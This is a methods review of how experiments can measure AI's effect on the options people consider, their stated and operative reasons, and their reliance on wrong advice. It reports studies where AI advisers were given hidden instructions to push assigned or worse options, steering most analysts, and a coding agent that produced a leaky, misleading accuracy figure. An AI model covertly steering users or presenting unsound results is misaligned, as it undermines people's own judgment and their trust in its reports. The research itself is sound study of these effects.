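### Five measures

Coders who don't know which study arm a list came from should merge duplicates before anyone counts the options. For example, "ask for more money" and "negotiate the salary" are one option.

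| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Count the distinct courses of action | Four variations on one idea count as four |
| Number of categories | Sort options into types fixed in advance and count the types | Depends on the choice of categories |
| Distance in meaning | Average the dissimilarity between pairs of options | Can pick up wording instead of ideas |
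| Share absent from the AI's output | Divide the options the AI did not offer by all options listed | People may think of the AI's options unaided |
| Effective number of options | Take the exponential of the entropy | Ignores how similar the options are |

The effective number accounts for how evenly a group spreads its attention. If pₖ is the share of all mentions that go to option k, then:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

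effective number = e^H

A group that mentions four options equally often has an effective number of options of 4. If 70% of mentions go to one option and 10% to each of the other three, the effective number is about 2.6. For a single person who lists each option once, the effective number equals the number of options listed, unless the experimenter weights the options, for example by the time spent on each.

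To measure distance in meaning, researchers usually run each text through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as:

diversity = E[1 − k(o, o′)]

Here o and o′ are two texts drawn at random, and k is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If k is 1 for identical options and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two random draws differ.

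The result can depend on which part of the text goes into the embedding model. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, and to explain each one briefly. Some people worked alone, some received metaphors from an AI, and others wrote their own metaphors and got AI help only with the explanations. The metaphors from people who got help with explanations were about as varied as those from people who worked alone, but their texts were significantly more alike when the explanations were included. Experimenters comparing option sets should therefore embed only a short statement of each option.

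The share of people's options that are absent from the AI's output also needs a no-AI baseline. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. They paired each unaided story with an AI idea generated for someone else on the same topic. The unaided stories averaged 82.9 out of 100 for similarity to these ideas. Stories by writers who could request one AI idea scored 4.3 points higher. Without the unaided stories for comparison, readers might have attributed nearly all of the similarity to the AI.

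### One person's options and a group's options

Imagine that four members of a village committee are deciding how to spend a grant.

| Member | Options without AI | Options with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | Playground, bus shelter | Playground, garden, path lights, defibrillator |
| Beth | Path lights, tool library | The same four |
| Carl | Garden, swimming lessons | The same four |
| Dina | Defibrillator, mobile library | The same four |

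The average member considers two options without the AI and four with it, but the committee's coverage falls from eight options to four. Its effective number of options also falls from 8 to 4, because the mentions are evenly spread in both cases. Each member gains three options and loses one of their own. The share of considered options that are absent from the AI's output falls from 50% to zero.

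Whether this is a loss depends on who is deciding. If Beth were spending her own money, she would have twice as many options, and it wouldn't matter to her that Carl had the same ones. But if the committee pools its ideas, nobody will propose the tool library. A trial should report both results, since a single score could hide either one.

Larger groups usually come up with more options, so experimenters should compare groups of equal size. They should also calculate the uncertainty by resampling people, not pairs of options, because each person's options appear in many pairs.

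A population in which only some people use AI can be more diverse than one in which everyone or no one does. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a formula in which x is the share of people who use the AI:

D(x) = (1 − x)² D(no AI) + x² D(AI) + 2x(1 − x) D(between)

D(between) is the average dissimilarity between something produced without the AI and something produced with it. Suppose the AI had suggested four options that no committee member would have thought of. Suppose also that we draw two people at random from a large population that otherwise resembles this committee, and one option from each person. The chance that the two options differ is 87.5% if nobody uses the AI, 75% if everyone does, and about 91% if half do. A trial that compares an AI arm with a no-AI arm measures only full adoption and no adoption, so it would miss the increase at partial adoption.

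### Evidence on individuals

In a study by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians listed 6.4 diagnoses on average before getting any help. After a second look, the lists averaged 6.9 diagnoses for clinicians with search tools and 7.6 for those who also had AMIE, a diagnostic language model from Google. Some of the extra diagnoses were useful, because the lists made with AMIE included the correct one more often (about 52% of cases, compared with 44% for search alone). Clinicians rarely dropped a correct diagnosis they had already listed (11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search alone). Everyone had made an unaided list first, though, so the experiment can't show what clinicians would have considered if they had started with the AI.

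In a pilot study, *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) found broader thinking among people who had to use AI. Participants imagined being a manager at a company that was hiding a product defect from customers, and explained what the company should do. Ten people could not use AI, ten could choose whether to use it, and nine had to use it. Coders who didn't know which condition each participant was in counted the perspectives (such as legal, technical or employee) and the kinds of counterargument in each answer.

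| AI use | Average number of perspectives | Average number of counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| Optional | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| Mandatory | 2.30 | 1.96 |

The difference in perspectives is statistically significant (p = 0.012), while the difference in counterarguments is not (p = 0.626). Most people in all three groups favoured telling customers about the defect.

With groups this small, both results are very uncertain. The reported means and standard deviations imply that mandatory use added between 0.1 and 2.8 perspectives compared with prohibition (95% confidence interval). The interval for counterarguments is −0.8 to 1.8, so the data are consistent with AI more than doubling them. Choi also recruited the groups separately instead of randomly assigning people, and relied on instructions to stop the prohibited group from using AI. Only one person in the optional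 group reported using AI, so that group's scores are weak evidence of AI's effects.

Choi's scores count the ways people look at the problem. They don't measure which options people consider, because the coding manual gives no points for actions such as recalling the product or offering compensation. Coders could count the actions people proposed in the same answers. They would also need the AI conversations to tell which perspectives people had taken from the AI.

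Design research gives some reason to expect that AI support narrows the options people consider. Designers often stick to features of an example they have seen, which researchers call fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) gave people an example and asked them to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. People who used an AI image generator showed more fixation than those who worked unaided, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Some moved away from the example but became fixated on the AI's images. An experimenter who checked only for features of the example would miss this. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents an AI sketching tool, notes that other experiments on AI and fixation have had conflicting results.

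### Evidence on groups

Most experiments on writing and idea generation have found that AI makes people's work more alike. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers rated stories as 8.1% more novel when the writer could request up to five AI ideas. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more similar to the average story in their group. With one idea available, similarity rose by 0.87 points, about a tenth of the range among unaided stories.

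Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a much larger effect in one task, inventing a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with other people's, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the unaided ideas overlapped. Across five experiments, AI use significantly reduced diversity in 37 of 45 comparisons. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, so outside information does not always make ideas converge.

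*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that AI help raises the creativity of individual work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowers the diversity of ideas by 0.86. The diversity estimate comes from only six observations in four studies.

Newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people use the AI for. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, metaphors became significantly more alike when the AI supplied them, but not when people thought of their own and the AI helped explain them. Without AI, non-native English speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did, but this difference was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the metaphors.

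Nguyen and colleagues got a different result when an AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text. Diversity was higher than among people working alone for scientific hypotheses, and slightly lower for stories. It fell most in a simulation where everyone copied the AI's answer. Using several models and personas instead of one model raised diversity in most settings. The disagreement with Dong and Yakura may be partly due to measurement. Nguyen and colleagues embedded whole answers, so people's own wording can add variety even if the underlying ideas are similar.

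These experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Qwen3, which are well behind today's best. Participants also created something rather than choosing between courses of action. When people make decisions, their choices may converge because they have learned something. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money and forecasting the stock market. Talking to an AI, compared with having no chat, brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Accuracy also improved on tasks with a correct answer. The experiment measured choices, so it doesn't show whether people considered fewer options.

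### Does an AI's prediction narrow the options?

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 1,305 people. The studies examined how people decide when they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. The task adapts Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

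Participants could take only Box B or take both Box A and Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. They knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted. (In reality, the AI made no predictions about anyone.)

| Choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
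|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. People who use causal reasoning therefore favor taking both, since their choice can't change what is in Box B. People who use evidential reasoning treat their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If p is the chance that the prediction matches the choice, they expect an average of 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both, so taking only Box B is better by their reasoning if p is above two thirds. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is right, so giving up the dollar isn't necessarily a mistake.

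In Study 1, with 200 people, 41% took only Box B when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random picker wheel decided the contents. In Study 2, with 601 people, 45% took only Box B with an AI they didn't interact with, and 42% did with an AI they chatted with first. With a random generator, 15.3% did, whether or not they had tried it beforehand. Across both studies combined, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The random device is a good control because the possible payoffs stay the same.

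Naito and Shirado estimate that, depending on what the AI predicted, people in the AI arms earned 10.7% to 42.9% less than people who always take both boxes. Some people in the random arms also gave up the dollar, so the loss caused by the AI is smaller than these figures.

Study 3 gave 303 people hypothetical stories. In one, a job candidate has finished interviewing at a company and must decide whether to accept an interview elsewhere. The company has already made its decision, based on a prediction of whether the candidate would pursue other interviews. Each participant read three stories, one with an AI's prediction, one with a human expert's and one with none. They gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of cases with an AI, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no prediction. The effect is therefore not specific to AI, and it was larger with human experts.

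In Study 4, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. When the AI always predicted "only Box B", the share taking only Box B stayed about the same. When it always predicted "both boxes", the share fell but was still 30.6% in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this figure with the 15.3% in Study 2's random arms, because Study 4 had no random arm.

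The four studies are good evidence that a supposed prediction changes what some people choose, and participants' explanations suggest that it changes their reasoning too. But the studies can't show that anyone considered fewer options, because people always had exactly two to choose from, including in the stories.

Naito and Shirado use "futures" to mean the four combinations of prediction and choice in the payoff table. Someone who trusts the AI completely would consider only the two in which it is right, but on average participants didn't rule out the other two. In Study 2, people in the AI arms expected the prediction to match their choice about 62 times in 100, compared with about 50 for the random generator. If a match and a mismatch count as two possibilities, these averages correspond to an effective number of possibilities of 1.94 with the AI and 2 without it. People who took only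 Box B and people who took both boxes had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so those beliefs alone can't explain the choice.

An open-ended version of the job-interview story could test whether predictions narrow the range of options people consider. Experimenters would leave out the two set answers and ask people what the candidate could do. Some might suggest postponing the second interview or asking the first company for an early answer. If people who read a prediction listed fewer options than people who didn't, that would be evidence of narrowing. Adding a group that reads a human expert's prediction would show whether the effect was specific to AI.

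## Measuring whether people's reasons change

Experimenters can ask people why they chose an option, which gives their stated reasons. They can also change the facts of the case and infer people's operative reasons from how their choices change. Operative reasons are the considerations that actually affect the choice, and this method also estimates the reason weight of each. An AI can change one kind of reason without the other. For example, an AI might give someone a better defence of a job they would have taken anyway, or lead them to care more about salary without their ever mentioning it.

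### Why sincere explanations can be wrong

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 rounds, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

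The same trick works on moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two statements on a survey that 160 people had just filled in. When the participants reviewed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

These experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false without the speaker knowing. They don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, since most choices involve no trickery. Expertise may not prevent such errors. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as the students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents largely insisted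 that they had relied on the property's features and the neighbourhood.

Stated reasons are still worth measuring because they are what professionals give when a patient or a court asks them to justify a decision. But a change in stated reasons is weak evidence about what drove the choice.

### Coding stated reasons

The usual method is to ask participants in both arms an open question, such as why they chose one option over the other. Two coders then mark which considerations each answer contains, using a list fixed in advance. Before coding, someone else has to record and remove phrases like "as the chatbot pointed out" so that they don't reveal which arm an answer came from. Answers influenced by an AI may also have a recognisable style, so reducing every answer to a plain list of points before coding makes the arms harder to tell apart.

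Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when a consideration is rare. Suppose each coder finds a mention of cost in 10% of answers, and they agree on 90% of answers. Two coders marking 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44

Many researchers would consider 0.44 too low and rewrite the coding instructions.

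Coders can also count how many answers repeat an argument that the AI made. For a baseline, experimenters can pair each unaided answer with someone else's AI conversation about the same decision, much as Doshi and Hauser paired unaided stories with AI ideas. If 70% of AI users repeat an argument from their own conversation, and 45% of unaided answers match one from the conversation they were paired with, the AI accounts for at most 25 points of the overlap. Even that may overstate the AI's effect on reasoning, because people give reasons for whatever they chose. If the AI persuades more people to take a job, more people will give reasons for taking it. Asking people for considerations on both sides avoids this problem, though it may prompt them to think of some they would otherwise have missed.

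Whether people name the AI as a source is a separate measure. People who explain why they chose a statistical method don't usually say which textbook taught it to them, so people who don't mention an AI aren't necessarily hiding its role or forgetting it. Experimenters should also ask directly where each reason came from, and check the answer against the conversation log to see whether the person or the AI raised that reason first.

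Having people think aloud can show which reasons they consider as they make a decision. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, had 25 physicians think aloud about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while using several AI interfaces. The interfaces combined eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. Some kinds helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the case or consider alternatives, while others led them to prefer a plan. Measuring only whether doctors accept the recommendation would miss most of these effects. To learn how much the AI added, experimenters could also have doctors think aloud about the same cases without it, and code their reasoning in the same way.

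People's use of AI can also differ from what they say about it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use a coding agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, while how much they actually delegated was closely related to how well they understood the work.

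The task also required participants to construct a substitute for who had left, because, as the instructions explained, the data did not record it. Without direction, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which produced a meaningless accuracy of about 90% or more. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this error. Someone could cite the high accuracy as a reason to trust the model, and a coder would record a sensible reason even though the person hadn't understood where the number came from. Coders should therefore score both whether a reason appears and whether it is sound in that case. Because everyone in the study used the agent and chose how much to delegate, the study can't show whether delegating caused the poorer understanding.

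### Estimating reason weights

To find operative reasons, experimenters give people a series of cases whose features vary at random and see which features affect their choices. Suppose people read descriptions of job offers and say whether they would accept. Pay is either high (1) or low (0), and the commute is either short (1) or long (0). For person i and offer j, with AI equal to 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the other:

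acceptᵢⱼ = α + β₁payⱼ + β₂commuteⱼ + γAIᵢ + δ₁(AIᵢ × payⱼ) + δ₂(AIᵢ × commuteⱼ) + errorᵢⱼ

Here β₁ is the weight of pay for people without the AI, and β₁ + δ₁ is the weight for people with it. The AI therefore changes the weight by δ₁, which statisticians call an interaction term because it measures how one variable changes the effect of another. The coefficient γ measures any change in willingness to accept the least attractive offer.

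Imagine these results:

| Offer | Accepted without AI | Accepted with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay, long commute | 20% | 20% |
| High pay, long commute | 50% | 70% |
| Low pay, short commute | 50% | 30% |
| High pay, short commute | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Without the AI, high pay and a short commute each raise acceptance by 30 percentage points. With it, high pay adds 50 points and a short commute adds 10. So δ₁ is +20 points, δ₂ is −20 and γ is zero. People accept half of the offers in both arms, so comparing only the acceptance rates would show no effect.

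The features have to vary independently. If well-paid offers always came with long commutes, nobody could separate the weights on pay and commute. Estimating interactions also takes a lot of data. If each person judges one offer, the standard error of δ₁ is twice that of the AI's effect on the average acceptance rate, so equal precision requires four times as many people. Giving each person many offers helps, but the analysis has to account for correlation between the same person's answers.

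Researchers often analyse yes-or-no choices with logistic regression. If the AI only makes people more consistent, all of their coefficients grow, which can look as if they care more about everything. Comparing the ratio of the weights avoids this problem. In the example, the ratio of the weight on pay to the weight on commute goes from 1:1 to 5:1, which greater consistency alone can't explain.

Measurement is harder when the AI recommends an answer in each case, because someone who copies every recommendation will appear to have adopted the AI's weights even if their own priorities haven't changed. Experimenters can randomly vary the recommendation while keeping the case the same, then include the recommendation as a separate variable in the regression. Alternatively, they can have people discuss the general problem with the AI and then judge new cases without its advice.

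In *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) studied how much weight people give to different reasons. They asked 2,140 laypeople to act as officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Some saw an algorithm's risk score. A score can change both what people believe about the risk and how much it matters to them, so Green and Chen examined how people's decisions related to the risk they perceived.

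In the pretrial setting, the score made people more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, it made people more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. More accurate predictions did not guarantee better decisions, because officials also have to consider a defendant's liberty or a family's need for repairs. Real officials, unlike the study's participants, may have firmer views on how to balance these aims.

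Newer experiments tend to examine reasons in other ways. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) builds three AI advisers from each participant's own values and uses eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matches both the decision that the participant's values favour and the reasons behind it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. Participants choose which adviser they would rather ask. This measures what people look for in an adviser. The same advisers could also test whether advice changes how much weight people give each reason, if participants judged varied cases before and after receiving advice and another group judged them both times without it. *Beyond Black Boxes* compares an AI designed for business strategy with general AI and with no AI. Its outcomes include people's beliefs and the quality of the theory behind their strategy.

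The weight people give to each reason may be more stable than their judgments. In the Duke study of repeated ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that the weight researchers put on originality, feasibility and clarity stayed stable between rounds, even though their ratings of the same idea changed. If that holds elsewhere, a change in weights after people use an AI would be harder to dismiss as noise.

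### A trial with randomly assigned leans

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how an AI agent affects experts' judgment calls. The three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the agent. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, each analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure it.

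The analysts worked with Claude Code, a coding agent, for about an hour. Each faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and then had to make a recommendation. For every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent was assigned to favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

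*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese account of the trial, gives the agreement for each decision.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
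| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or adjusting for differences in levels | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

The average is 86%, compared with the 50% that would be expected if the lean had no effect. Let a be the share of people who choose option A when the agent leans towards A, and b the share who choose A when it leans towards B. If each lean comes up half the time:

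agreement = ½a + ½(1 − b)

a − b = 2 × agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

Reversing the agent's lean changes the share choosing A by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody deliberately goes against the agent, 72% of people in an average decision would choose whichever option it favoured. The other 28% would choose the same option either way, and half of them would match the agent's lean by chance, which brings the total matching it back to 86%.

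The counterfactual in this calculation is an agent with the opposite lean. If n is the share who would choose A with no AI, then:

a − b = (a − n) + (n − b)

The 72 points are the sum of two effects, and the trial can't divide them. Suppose a is 86% and b is 14%.

| Would choose A with no AI | Effect of an agent leaning towards A | Effect of an agent leaning towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +36 points | −36 points |
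| 80% | +6 points | −66 points |
| 86% | 0 points | −72 points |

In the last row, an agent that favours A leaves the overall pattern of choices as it would have been without AI. The direction ordinary agents lean therefore matters a great deal. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts would have split evenly on their own, such an agent could make most of their analyses alike, though it might argue less firmly than one told to take a side.

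Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, but 新智元 reports that they chose to do so. Six of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those using the agent. The gap in errors is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it doesn't establish that the agent prevented errors, because the analysts chose whether to use AI. For the same reason, the 11 can't provide an unbiased estimate of n, and an estimate from so small a group would be imprecise even if its members had been assigned at random.

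Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues that compared a neutral AI adviser with advisers that had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. People rated their options in financial or emotional dilemmas before and after talking to an adviser. The advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. A neutral adviser is probably a closer stand-in for no AI than an opposed one, but it can still introduce considerations people wouldn't have thought of.

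### From analytical choices to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the analysts' final advice. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

The agent still influenced the recommendation. Each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%, so the earlier choices settled much of the answer before the analysts reached the final question. In an exploratory analysis, the four randomly assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A trial that measured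 only the lean on the last decision would have missed most of this influence.

KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where the analyst had already taken a side, analysts switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, compared with 6% if it agreed. This comparison is useful because these analysts already had a view, and the coin flip still determined whether the agent opposed it. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the materials and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued for different choices on two points, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

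Afterwards, the analysts explained each decision without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People who had followed every analytical lean were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had departed from at least one (71 and 73 out of 100).

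The 77% figure has no baseline. An analyst who picked difference-in-differences unaided would probably defend it with the standard argument that it removes fixed differences between farms, and the agent would have used that argument too. Comparing each explanation with what a different participant's agent said for the same option would show how much overlap to expect anyway. The near-verbatim passages are better evidence that people took their reasons from the agent. The 15% figure is a poor estimate of how many people would have credited the agent if asked, because participants were asked why they had chosen an option, not who had suggested it.

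The trial used a single task with invented data and participants who knew the methods but not farming, which limits how far its results generalise. Just under a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. None of this is likely to account for a 72-point effect, but the effect could be quite different in size for people working on problems they know well.

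### Opinionated writing assistants

Experiments on writing assistants do have no-AI arms. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text for one side. The assistant's side affected both the opinions in people's posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The survey matters because people might accept a suggested sentence to save typing without believing it.

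Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other issues. They also showed some people similar arguments as ordinary text. The writing assistant had a stronger effect than the text, so the content of the arguments can't account for all of the assistant's influence. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. One possible explanation is that people who write an argument in their own name come to see it as theirs, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defend an opinion they never gave.

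These experiments show that an AI can shift people's attitudes from what they would have been without it, which the assigned-lean trial could not show. But an attitude survey doesn't distinguish someone who has learned a new fact about social media from someone who now cares more about, say, free expression than about teenagers' sleep. Researchers could also estimate how much weight people give these considerations by asking them to judge a set of varied cases, such as proposed rules for social media with different benefits and drawbacks.

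### When adopting an argument is a loss

The agent in the assigned-lean trial gave honest arguments for defensible options. An analyst who found one of those arguments convincing and used it did what people do when they listen to a good colleague. Some accounts base autonomy on responding to reasons, and on those accounts it's hard to see what the analyst has lost.

This is concerning because a coin flip determined which argument they heard. Many of them would apparently have accepted the opposite case just as readily, so the argument they gave supports their option but doesn't explain why they preferred it. Unaided choices can also be arbitrary, as when an analyst favours a method because a supervisor did. But different supervisors favour different methods, while one widely used agent may push everyone towards the same one. A signature on a report is also supposed to be evidence that someone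 weighed the alternatives.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or went along. Three follow-up tests could help distinguish the two, provided people in a no-AI arm take them too.

In a rebuttal test, experimenters give people a sound objection to the reason they stated. If their choice depends on that reason, some people should change their answer. A second group gets an objection to a reason they didn't give, which shows how many people change their answer just because someone challenged them. Suppose that, in the no-AI arm, 40% change their answer after an objection to their own reason and 10% after an irrelevant one, while in the AI arm the figures are 25% and 15%. The difference is 30 points without the AI and 10 with it, which suggests that AI users' stated reasons had less to do with their choices. Someone with several good reasons may rightly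 keep their answer after losing one, so experimenters should ask for all of a person's reasons before objecting to any.

Another test is to ask people for the best case against their choice and have judges rate it without knowing which arm each person was in. A good second question would be how their conclusions would change under the alternatives, which Turner argues analysts should be able to explain. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so people who relied on it may do badly on this test. People who worked alone may do badly too if they never considered the other option. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest case for each side or ask for the user's view first. A trial could randomly assign people to these versions and measure whether they improve the opposing cases people write.

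Experimenters can also ask the same questions again weeks later, without the AI. A view that disappears was probably never well supported, although people forget good arguments too. A view that lasts is harder to interpret, because both evidence and false feedback can have lasting effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that evidence-based conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) led people to believe they had given different answers to political questions and asked them to explain those answers. Some of the resulting change in attitude remained a week later. Repeating the rebuttal test at the later session would show whether people still have a reason for their view or remember only the conclusion.

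## Measuring how people handle wrong advice

When a decision has a right answer, experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Aviation psychologists did this in flight simulators in the 1990s, and researchers now do much the same with chatbots. When a decision has several defensible answers, researchers need other tests, such as randomly assigning which answer the advice leans toward.

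### Automation bias in the cockpit

Airliners have automated systems that detect faults and recommend what to do about them. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They define automation bias as the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information and checking it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

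Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared students with and without an automated aid to find out how many problems people would have missed without automation. The 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

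| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave the wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall, but they missed about 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it.

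Skitka did not compare commission errors between the two groups, reasoning that people without the aid had no instruction to follow. But those people could still press the wrong button, so a baseline is possible. The "about 6" in the table is the unaided total minus the other unaided scores. It suggests that students almost never made these mistakes without the aid.

Following the aid in these cases is hard to defend, because Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Students also underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81% on average when the actual figure was 94%. Their joystick tracking was not significantly better than that of students without the aid, so there is little sign that they followed the aid to save attention for tracking.

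A later experiment in the same report tested several remedies on 144 students. Neither kind of error fell significantly when the experimenters added a second crew member, showed the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or told students in training that they must check every one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on omissions. An organisation that relies on a second reviewer to catch an AI's mistakes should test whether the reviewer catches them.

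### What to count

Four measures cover most of what a trial needs.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Gain from right advice | Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with no AI |
| Loss from wrong advice | Accuracy with no AI minus accuracy with wrong advice |
| Rate of switching to wrong advice | Among people whose pre-advice answer differed from the wrong advice, the share who end up giving it |
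| Rate of keeping a correct answer | Among people who were right before seeing wrong advice, the share who are still right afterwards |

Suppose 100 people answer a question and then see wrong advice from an AI. Of the 60 who were right at first, 39 keep their answer, 18 switch to the AI's and three change to some other wrong answer. Of the 40 who were wrong at first, ten had already given the AI's answer. Of the other 30, 15 switch to it and two switch to the right answer.

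- The rate of keeping a correct answer is 39 ÷ 60 = 65%.
- The rate of switching to wrong advice is (18 + 15) ÷ (60 + 30) = 37%.
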